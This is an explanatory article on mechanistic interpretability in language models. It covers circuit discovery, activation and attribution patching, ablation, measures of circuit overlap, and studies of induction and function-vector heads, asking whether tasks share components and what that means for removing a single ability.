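# Shared circuits and features across tasks in language models, and what they mean for removing a single ability

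## What circuits and features are, and how sharing between tasks is measured

Language models that score well on one test of ability tend to score well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used factor analysis to find that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found positive correlations between all 12 of its tests, with a mean of 0.73. One explanation is that the tests draw on the same subskills, which are pieces of computation such as copying an earlier word or adding two digits. A model that gets better at adding digits would then get better at every task that needs it, and removing one ability should damage others. The correlations don't show whether this explanation is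 right, since bigger models trained on more text could improve at everything through separate computations for each task. Some tests also barely correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the correlation between a code-writing test and a test of hard general knowledge was just 0.04, though that analysis included pairs of tests with data from as few as five models.

Looking inside a model is a more direct way to test whether tasks share parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a network carry out a task, and by what steps. Researchers usually explain a task by finding its circuit, the small set of parts and connections that produces the model's behaviour on that task. Once they have circuits for two tasks, they can count the parts the circuits share, test whether one circuit can do the other's task, and see what stops working when they switch the shared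 parts off.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds its output to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, at the last word of a sentence, a head might copy information about the subject from four words back. The MLP block works on each position separately. It passes the stream's contents through a large bank of hidden units, called neurons, and adds the result back to the stream. Because every output is added to the same stream, any part can directly affect any later part, so researchers treat the model as a graph,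 with parts as nodes and the connections between them as edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model which circuit researchers often study, has 32,491 edges.

Here, a component is a whole attention head or MLP block. Neurons are much smaller units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, each with between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Saying that two tasks share a part is therefore a much stronger claim when the part is a neuron than when it is a component.

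A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents one property of the input or of the planned output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes features this way. The direction may involve many neurons, so that no single neuron represents the property. In superposition, a model stores more features than its internal activity has dimensions, so the features share neurons and overlap slightly.

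### Finding a circuit

The search starts from a pair of inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the example of subject–verb agreement. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which a competent model continues with "are". The corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The model's preference is measured as the probability it gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones.

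Activation patching then works like this:

1. Run the model on one of the inputs and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on the other input, but at one chosen part overwrite the activity with the saved value.
3. See how far the number moves.
4. Repeat for every part of interest.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of corrupted input determines what the experiment can find. Their prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching in activity from the Italian version of the prompt picks out the parts that track the language. Parts that behave identically on both inputs don't show up. A count of shared parts can therefore miss some, since two tasks could both depend on the same piece of sentence processing,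 but neither circuit would include it if neither pair of inputs disturbs it.

The result of patching also depends on its direction. Noising copies corrupted activity into the clean run to find which parts break the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activity into the corrupted run to find which parts restore the right answer. If a part C needs correct input from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, while denoising A alone does nothing because B is still wrong. If correct input from either A or B is enough, noising A alone changes nothing because B still supplies the right value. Denoising either one restores the right answer, so denoising finds both.

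Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each part, which is slow for tens of thousands of edges and hopeless for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate:

score of a part ≈ (its activity on the corrupted input − its activity on the clean input) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the answer's score would change if that part's activity changed a little. Activity is usually a list of numbers, so the multiplication is usually a dot product. Two forward runs and one backward pass give scores for every part at once.

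Attribution patching can misjudge a part's effect because it uses the slope at one point, and the slope can change between the clean and corrupted activities. Suppose a part raises the answer's score by 1 per unit of activity, but only up to an activity of 2, after which the score levels off. Its activity is 4 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, so patching in the corrupted activity lowers the answer's score by 2. But the slope at the clean input is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero and the part is left out of the circuit.

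Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, is the repair that Hanna and colleagues proposed in the 2024 paper. It keeps the activity difference but averages the gradient over m points along the straight line between the two inputs, usually with m = 5:

score ≈ (corrupted activity − clean activity) × (1/m) × (sum of the gradients at the m points)

In the invented case, if the activity changes evenly along the line, the slopes at five points, starting from the corrupted end, are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, which gives an estimated change of −2.4, close to the true −2.

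The repair in EAP-IG seems to matter quite a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of only 0.27 between plain attribution scores and exact patching effects, with the estimates about twice the real size. In the 2024 tests on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated with exact ones at above 0.8 on every task. For subject–verb agreement, the circuits produced by plain attribution could not do the task at all until they had 1,000 edges, because the method had missed the essential edge from the input to the lowest MLP block. EAP-IG is still an approximation. It ranked the top few dozen edges better than the plain method did, but it was no better at ranking the full list. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes Guided-AP, which patches a small number of parts exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates.

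Researchers have to choose a cutoff to turn scores into a circuit. Some keep a fixed share of the parts, say the top 10%. Others keep adding edges until the circuit on its own recovers 85% of the model's performance. Every measure of overlap between circuits depends on this choice.

### Switching parts off

Ablation means switching off part of a model, or replacing its activity with something neutral, to see what fails. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the part's average activity over many inputs. Alternative-input ablation replaces it with the part's activity on a different input, which is the same operation as noising.

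A part's activity is seldom zero when a model runs normally, so setting it to zero may give later layers values unlike any that occurred in training. The model can then fail whether or not the part mattered for the task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise this objection to earlier attempts to find a "language network" inside models. Some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times the magnitude of others in their layer, and just rounding their values is enough to ruin a model. If a method happens to select those neurons, zeroing them will destroy the model's language ability along with all its other abilities. The problem looks smaller for whole components. When Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations with mean ablation, the two sets of accuracy drops correlated at 0.97 for components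 and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

Researchers use ablation to establish three different properties, and it is easy to prove one of them and claim another.

- **Necessity:** the task fails when the circuit is gone. Cutting a tenth of a model's components will hurt almost anything, so Li and Subramani also remove a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They subtract the accuracy left after removing the circuit from the accuracy left after removing the random set, and divide by the intact model's accuracy. If the intact model scores 90%, the random cut leaves 80% and the circuit cut leaves 20%, necessity is 60/90, or 0.67.
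- **Sufficiency:** the circuit can do the task when everything outside it is neutralised.
- **Specificity:** removing a task's circuit harms that task more than other tasks. Li and Subramani hold the task fixed and swap the circuits. Their specificity gap is the accuracy task A loses when its own circuit goes, minus the average it loses when other tasks' circuits go. That way a task that is simply fragile doesn't pass for one with a circuit of its own.

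A circuit can be necessary for addition and have no specificity whatever, if removing it ruins spelling and geography just as badly.

The opposite error is to treat a part as unimportant because removing it changes little, when another part may have taken over its role. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that normally do nothing for a task but start doing it once a researcher ablates the usual head. In one case, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so only 30% of the original effect was visible. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) singles out another common mistake, which is to infer from a large patching effect that a part is the only mechanism for a behaviour. Other pathways may serve equally well.

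### Counting shared parts

The standard measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which some papers call intersection over union, or IoU. For circuits A and B:

J(A, B) = (number of parts in both) / (number of parts in either)

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. Scores in between are lower than most people would guess. For example, two circuits of 10 parts each that share 6 parts have 14 different parts between them, so they score 6/14, or about 0.43, even though each shares 60% of its parts with the other.

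A Jaccard index is hard to interpret without knowing the value expected by chance. If two circuits are chosen at random, each containing a fraction p of a model's parts, then on average a fraction p² of the parts are in both circuits and 2p − p² are in at least one. Dividing the first by the second gives an expected index of about p/(2 − p).

| Share of all parts in each circuit | Jaccard index expected by chance |
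|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |

An overlap of 0.05 is about what chance would produce between two circuits that each take up a tenth of the model, but it is about a hundred times the chance level if each circuit takes up a thousandth.

Even that baseline is too low, because it assumes that every component is equally likely to be in a circuit. In the 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues found circuits for a range of language, reasoning and fact-recall tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Every circuit contained every MLP block, a pattern they call the "MLP backbone". For example, suppose a model has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Two 70-component circuits that each contain all 28 blocks and 42 randomly chosen heads would share between two and three heads on average. They would score about 0.28, over five times the uniform chance level, even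 if the tasks were unrelated.

Differences in circuit size can also make the score misleading. A 10-part circuit entirely inside a 40-part circuit scores only 0.25. Some papers therefore add recall, the fraction of one circuit's parts that the other contains. In this example, recall is 1 for the smaller circuit and 0.25 for the larger one.

A low overlap score is also hard to interpret. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several sparse circuits for the same task in the same model that each reproduce the behaviour but barely overlap. Little overlap between the circuits for two different tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

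### Running one task with another task's circuit

The Jaccard index gives a crucial part and a marginal one the same weight. Cross-task faithfulness avoids this by testing whether the circuit found for task B can carry out task A. The researcher runs the model on a clean input from task A, leaves the connections in B's circuit alone, and overwrites all the others with their activity on the corrupted input from task A. The result goes on a scale between the two ordinary runs:

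F(A, B) = (score with only B's circuit intact − score on the corrupted input) / (score on the clean input − score on the corrupted input)

If the agreement score for task A is 0.8 on clean inputs, −0.6 on corrupted ones, and 0.1 with only task B's circuit intact, then F is 0.7/1.4, or 0.5. This means task B's circuit recovers half of the behaviour on task A. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, stress that only the list of connections is taken from task B, and all the activity comes from task A's inputs.

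F can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, small differences produce large values of F. "Neutralised" is also too strong a word, because the rest of the model still runs on the corrupted input. That input may differ from the clean one by only a single word, so the circuit still has access to whatever the two inputs have in common.

Overlap and cross-task faithfulness agree when overlap is very high or very low, but can diverge in between. In the 2024 work on GPT-2 small, the two measures correlated at 0.86 across pairs of tasks. The circuits for naming the country a capital belongs to and naming the category a word belongs to ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task, probably because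 the category circuit was much larger. The overlap index is symmetrical, so a single value could not have predicted both results. Two variants of a number-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each circuit worked well on the other's task. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few heavily used connections may support several tasks, in which case the tasks depend heavily on the same connections despite a small overlap.

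### Three readings of a shared part

Li and Subramani discuss several reasons why two tasks might share a part, assuming the measurements are correct. These reasons reduce to three interpretations.

When two tasks use the same part of a model, that part may perform the same subskill in both. The best-known candidates are induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Or the part may do general work that every task needs, such as converting tokens into a usable form. It may instead hold different features for each task, which superposition makes likely in a part as large as an MLP block.

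| Reading | Remove the whole part | Remove only the features task A uses there |
|---|---|---|
| Same subskill | A and B fail, as do other tasks that need the subskill; the rest survive | A and B both fail |
| General machinery | Nearly every task fails | Nearly every task fails |
| Different features, same place | A and B fail | A fails; B survives, perhaps with slight damage |

The usual experiment ablates a shared head or block and finds that both tasks fail, a result consistent with every row of the table. To distinguish a shared subskill from general machinery, researchers must also test tasks that should not need the subskill. They must ablate neurons or features, rather than whole heads or blocks, to distinguish it from features that happen to be neighbours. Backup components can make either test misleading, because a task may still work after the part it normally uses is removed.

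General-purpose components account for some of the sharing, but apparently not all of it. When the 2025 study excluded the connections common to every circuit, most of them between MLP blocks, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap between tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

A shared subskill would explain why two abilities improve together, and so would general machinery that improves with scale. Features that are only neighbours would not explain this, but removing one crudely would still damage both tasks. Damage to both tasks after an ablation is therefore not by itself evidence that the two abilities share a subskill.

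## Induction heads: one copying mechanism used by many tasks

Copying is probably the best-understood subskill. Text often repeats itself. Once a surname has followed a first name, it will probably follow it again, and the same goes for variable names in a program. Induction heads, which continue such repetitions, form in language models of every size that have more than one layer. They are also one stage of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose which of two names completes a sentence. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that induction heads might explain most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, which would make copying a very widely shared subskill. Later experiments confirmed that these heads do the copying, but found that other heads matter more when a model learns a task from examples.

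### How an induction head copies

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position. It then moves information from the positions where the key best matches the query. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, say "Priya Raman", and A turns up again some way later. Two heads in different layers together predict B:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends one step back and adds a record to the residual stream that the token before this one was A.
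2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its keys depend on the records that the previous-token head left, so the best match is B, the position marked "preceded by A".
3. The induction head attends to B and copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the probability that the model gives to B as the next token.

This takes at least two layers, because the second step needs the output of the first. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

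Researchers use that generality to find the heads. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens twice over, so that knowledge of language is no help, and compute an induction score for each head:

induction score = average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first copy

A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. The score measures attention on artificial text, so a high-scoring head may well have other roles on ordinary text.

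### The 2022 case for a general mechanism

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the model's weights, improved sharply over the same period and then stayed level. When the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too.

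They measured in-context learning through the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The difference is large if the model predicts much better once it has more text to go on.

Literal copying could not explain most in-context learning by itself, so Olsson and colleagues proposed that the same heads also match tokens that are only similar. Given A\* B\* ... A, where A\* resembles A, the head would make a token resembling B\* more likely. If A\* and A are the same word in two languages, the head would translate a sentence word by word. They found heads in larger models that behaved this way, but could not prove that induction heads do so in general.

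The evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues rated it strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, where they could ablate the heads and work out the mechanism from the weights. They rated it medium but still causal for small models with MLP blocks. In large models, the many layers and MLP blocks made the circuitry too hard to work out, so the evidence was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time in training. They rated this evidence medium and correlational. The two could appear together because both depend on some third change.

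### Copying heads and task heads

"In-context learning" commonly refers to either the loss difference or few-shot accuracy. Few-shot accuracy measures how often the model answers a new case correctly after a prompt with a few worked examples, such as countries with their capitals. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two measures depend on different heads.

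The rival candidates to induction heads were function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task itself. Researchers average a head's activity over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer reveals the task, and put the averaged activity back into that one head. The head's function-vector score is how far this restores the correct answer. A head that scores highly has supplied something like "give the capital", which copying from the shuffled prompt could not provide.

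Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score. Ablating the top induction heads would therefore also remove some heads that carry task information.

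So when the researchers removed induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and when they removed function-vector heads, they spared the top 2% by induction score. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing each head's activity with its average, then tested the model on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. With exclusion, in models above 1 billion parameters, it hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy badly, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally, which helps to explain why earlier work on small models considered induction heads so important. However,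 in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did.

Some function-vector heads may still begin as induction heads. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with saved checkpoints from training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step toward learning the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that some heads may do both jobs at once, in which case two separate computations would share the same head.

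*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exclusion test on three 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary model. Another grew during training by duplicating blocks of layers, which then trained separately. The third was looped, running one block of layers twice on every pass. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads harmed the loss difference more.

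However, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. Both lost more few-shot performance when the researchers removed larger fractions of those heads. In the grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads came from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the twelve came from only two of those four. The way developers build a model partly determines how much its few-shot ability depends on copying heads and how many near-duplicates of those heads it has.

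### Passing on a function instead of a token

An arrangement like the induction circuit can also carry something more abstract than a token. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". A model that has picked up the pattern answers 7. The researchers traced the extra step in Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, with path patching, which replaces a part's activity only along chosen routes to later parts. They propose that it works like this:

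1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers have already arrived at 2 as the expected answer.
2. At the next token, which is 3, previous-token heads attend back to the "=" and record the discrepancy.
3. At the "=" in "3+3=", function-induction heads attend to the earlier answers, retrieve the discrepancy and write out "+1".
4. Consolidation heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum, 6, to give 7.

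The second and third steps resemble token copying, because one set of heads marks a position with what came before it and another set retrieves the mark later. The "+1" function is split among several heads. One raises the score of x + 1, another lowers the score of x − 1, another lowers the score of x, and another raises the scores of all digits above x. When Ye and colleagues added up the outputs of nine such heads, the sum behaved like "+1".

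With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 got 86% of the off-by-one problems right. The researchers then ablated six function-induction heads by replacing each head's activity with its activity on a prompt of ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads changed little. This is good evidence that the six function-induction heads carry the "+1" function. But the ablation left them running as they do in normal addition, so it doesn't show that they could be deleted outright without harming ordinary arithmetic.

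The same six heads turned out to matter for several other tasks:

- adding two to every sum instead of one
- multiple-choice questions where the examples shift each answer on by one letter, so that A becomes B
- a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet
- addition in base 8

Ablating the heads cut accuracy substantially on all four and pushed the model back towards the unshifted answer. Some accuracy remained on the shifted questions and the cipher, so other heads must contribute there.

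Base 8 fits in the list because a base-10 sum becomes a base-8 sum with a small correction when a digit carries. Gemma-2 usually failed to make the correction, getting 16 of 100 problems right where both digits needed changing and 14 of 100 where only the last digit did. With the six heads ablated, it never changed a digit.

This is fairly direct evidence of a shared subskill, because the same heads apply a shift to numbers in one task and to letters in another. The range of tasks is narrow because every one has a shift as its second step, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the heads can induce arbitrary functions. These heads are also distinct from the function-vector heads. In Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter Meta model, the function-vector heads are all before layer 20, while the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31.

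### Backup heads

Removing a subskill is harder when other heads can also perform it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how much of GPT-2 small's copying depends on the heads that researchers had already identified. Wang first used the model's weights alone to compute how closely the directions each head writes to in the residual stream align with the directions each later head reads from. Grouping the model's 144 heads by their strongest links produced five communities. One community of thirty heads included all five known induction heads and two of the three heads that write out the answer in the name-selection circuit.

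To test copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat:

induction gain = average loss on the first copy − average loss on the second copy

The first copy is unpredictable, so any improvement on the second must come from the prompt. Wang then froze sets of heads at their average activity and measured how much of the improvement disappeared.

| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Share of induction gain lost |
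|---|---|
| Five known induction heads | 60.8% |
| The whole thirty-head community | 94.7% |
| Thirty random heads, matched by layer (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

About two-fifths of the gain survived when the five known heads were removed, so other heads must also be able to copy. Wang reports that the other 25 members of the community do almost nothing individually, so a search that ablates one head at a time would miss them. Some may be true backups and others may supply the records that induction heads need, but freezing the whole community doesn't show which heads do which.

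Removing the five obvious heads from GPT-2 small leaves much of its copying ability in place, but removing all thirty takes out a fifth of the model's attention heads, including some it uses to select names.

Wang also tried a much smaller cut, deleting only two directions from the residual stream. Wang first identified the ten directions that the model's heads and its input and output matrices used most, then chose the two most closely tied to a token's position relative to its content. Deleting them removed 92.3% of the induction gain in GPT-2 small and 89.5% in Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Deleting two random directions removed 0.2% in each model.

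The damage went far beyond copying. Loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 in GPT-2 small and by 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B. Because loss is logarithmic, the typical probability of the correct next token fell about fivefold in GPT-2 small and more than five-thousandfold in Pythia-6.9B. Those two directions are necessary for copying, and in Pythia-6.9B they are also necessary for nearly everything else.

In larger models, copying also seems to be spread across many heads. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a random list of 500 words, then repeated a word from the middle and recorded the probability of the word that had followed it in the list. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, this probability was 0.0042 after they ablated the top induction head and 0.0002 after they ablated the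 top 100. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. Ablating random heads usually raised the probability.

The decline was uneven but gradual, and no small set of heads accounted for all of it. Ablating heads only in the top half or only in the bottom half of the layers had less effect than ablating the same number across all layers. In a separate test, the Llama and Qwen models had to reproduce lists of 14 letters in order. Removing induction heads again hurt performance more than removing random heads.

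### Different circuits for the same copying task

Alternative routes also complicate the comparison of circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only the tokens. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors and then the same five tokens again, and the model had to produce the target. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters by removing, one at a time, the edges that made little difference to the output.

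Average edge overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.76 in the smallest model but only 0.37 in the largest, still far above the 0.014 or so expected by chance for circuits of that size. Repeated searches within a single band gave an overlap of only 0.39 in the largest model, so the 0.37 alone could misleadingly suggest that the model copies rare and common words by partly separate means.

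The circuits for the five conditions apparently rely mainly on shared edges. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges found in only one condition recovered no performance on their own. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band where they were found, depending on the model. The common edges connected previous-token heads and induction heads. In the largest model, these included all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern of attention.

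As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. The same procedure detected two different mechanisms in these models, so it can detect at least some real differences. But it compared connections between whole components, so it could have missed differences between features inside them.

An overlap of 0.37 between the circuits for two tasks is therefore compatible with a single shared mechanism. It also matters whether a circuit is described by its heads or by its connections. Keeping every outgoing connection from the components in the common core, rather than only those the search had selected, raised accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points. A circuit described as a list of heads can therefore look much more complete than the set of connections researchers found.

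Copying was easy to destroy even though several circuits could perform it. Cutting one circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six, presumably because each circuit includes most of the common core.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

Ablation shows what a finished model uses, but not whether the model needed induction heads to learn its other abilities. This matters because function-vector heads often start out as induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether they were needed by changing the training. They called their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text.

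HAPAX leaves the training text unchanged but excludes some tokens from the loss. If a pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred in the same stretch of text, the second token of the repeated pair doesn't count. After one "Priya Raman", for example, the model isn't trained to predict the next "Raman" that follows "Priya". Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

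The HAPAX model's final accuracy at copying repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. After 5,000 steps, a third model, which dropped the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The smaller training signal therefore didn't cause the drop. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached an induction score above 80% at some point in training, but only one did in HAPAX. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

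The researchers then tested 34 few-shot tasks in which the model must produce its own answer, such as a capital city or a translation. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score by copying it. The researchers therefore also ran a version of the test using only examples whose answers differed from the right one.

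| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The two models performed about equally well with standard examples. When copying could not help, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the answer no longer appeared in the examples, which shows how much it had relied on copying. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX and still mattered for these tasks. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training.

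This is strong evidence against the idea that a sudden increase in induction heads has to come first. It doesn't rule out that a little induction helps, since the HAPAX model kept about a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy. A stricter version, which also excluded near-repeats such as the same word with and without a leading space, cut copying by 89%. When the answer was absent, 26 tasks showed significant differences, and the stricter version still beat the ordinary model on 16 of them, but it did worse with standard examples. The main comparison used one training run for each method, though extra runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Accuracy was low throughout, with translation at only 4–6%, so harder kinds of few-shot learning could depend on induction in ways these models were too weak to reveal.

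Among the tasks where the two models differed significantly, the HAPAX model did worse on nearly all of those whose answer has to come from the prompt. Its loss on ordinary text after 5,000 steps was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model, because so much of ordinary text is repetition. At positions that induction could not have predicted, its loss was lower than the ordinary model's. Weakening copying therefore did most of its damage where copying is needed, as one would expect if copying is a subskill that many tasks share.

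Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead trained models on extra copying examples. They mixed short snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, and phased them out as training went on. At 130 million and 500 million parameters, induction heads emerged in earlier layers than in models trained on natural text alone, but scores on standard few-shot benchmarks barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of tasks much like those in the function-vector studies.

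Sabry and Belz then tested how much the 1-billion-parameter models depended on their induction heads by removing the top 2% in each layer. Few-shot accuracy fell by 19.5% in the model trained on natural text and by 14.5% in the one with extra copying practice. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. The extra practice seems to have produced more redundant heads, so losing the strongest ones mattered less.

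The drops are larger than Yin and Steinhardt's results would suggest, but Sabry and Belz did not exclude heads that also had high function-vector scores, so losing those heads may explain part of the drops. Either way, a high induction score poorly predicts what a model would lose without that head.

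## Comparing circuits by hand: names, coloured objects and ordered sequences

Induction heads are often only one stage of a longer circuit, so two tasks could share that stage and nothing else. To find out whether tasks share longer chains of steps, researchers have traced whole circuits for a few tasks and compared them head by head. This takes a lot of work, but unlike counting shared parts, it gives evidence of what each head does in each task.

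### Two tasks that end in copying

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. In the name task, one sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, and the next begins "Robert gave a ring to". The correct continuation is "Matthew". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in all 1,000 test prompts. In the coloured-objects task, the prompt gives a solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks what colour the pencil is. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

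Researchers had traced the name circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022, and Merullo and colleagues found the same stages in GPT-2 Medium:

1. At the second "Robert", duplicate-token heads and induction heads mark the name as a repeat.
2. Inhibition heads pick up that mark and write a signal at the end of the prompt that steers later heads away from "Robert".
3. Mover heads attend to names and copy whatever they attend to into the prediction. With "Robert" suppressed, most of their attention goes to "Matthew".

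The circuit also includes a negative mover head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. In GPT-2 Medium it attends to the second "Robert", and patching it had a larger effect than patching any other head.

The coloured-objects circuit has a different middle stage:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token heads and induction heads mark the word as a repeat.
2. Content-gatherer heads bring information to the end of the prompt about which object the question concerns.
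3. Mover heads attend to the three colours and copy the one that gets the most attention.

The name circuit uses the repeated word to rule out an answer, while the coloured-objects circuit uses it to find one.

To check the role of the content-gatherer heads, Merullo and colleagues blocked three of these heads' attention from the end of the prompt to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

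They then defined each circuit as the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads found in either one, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would score about 0.04. Of the other seven heads, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the name circuit, and three content-gatherer heads were only in the coloured-objects circuit. The count covers attention heads only, because the search did not patch the MLP blocks.

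### Repairing one task with heads from the other

The inhibition heads are active during the coloured-objects task, even though they aren't part of its circuit. They attend to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, so they suppress right and wrong answers alike. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if inhibition heads influence mover heads in general, not just in the name task, then making them attend to the wrong colours should help the model choose the right one. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

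| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy on coloured objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

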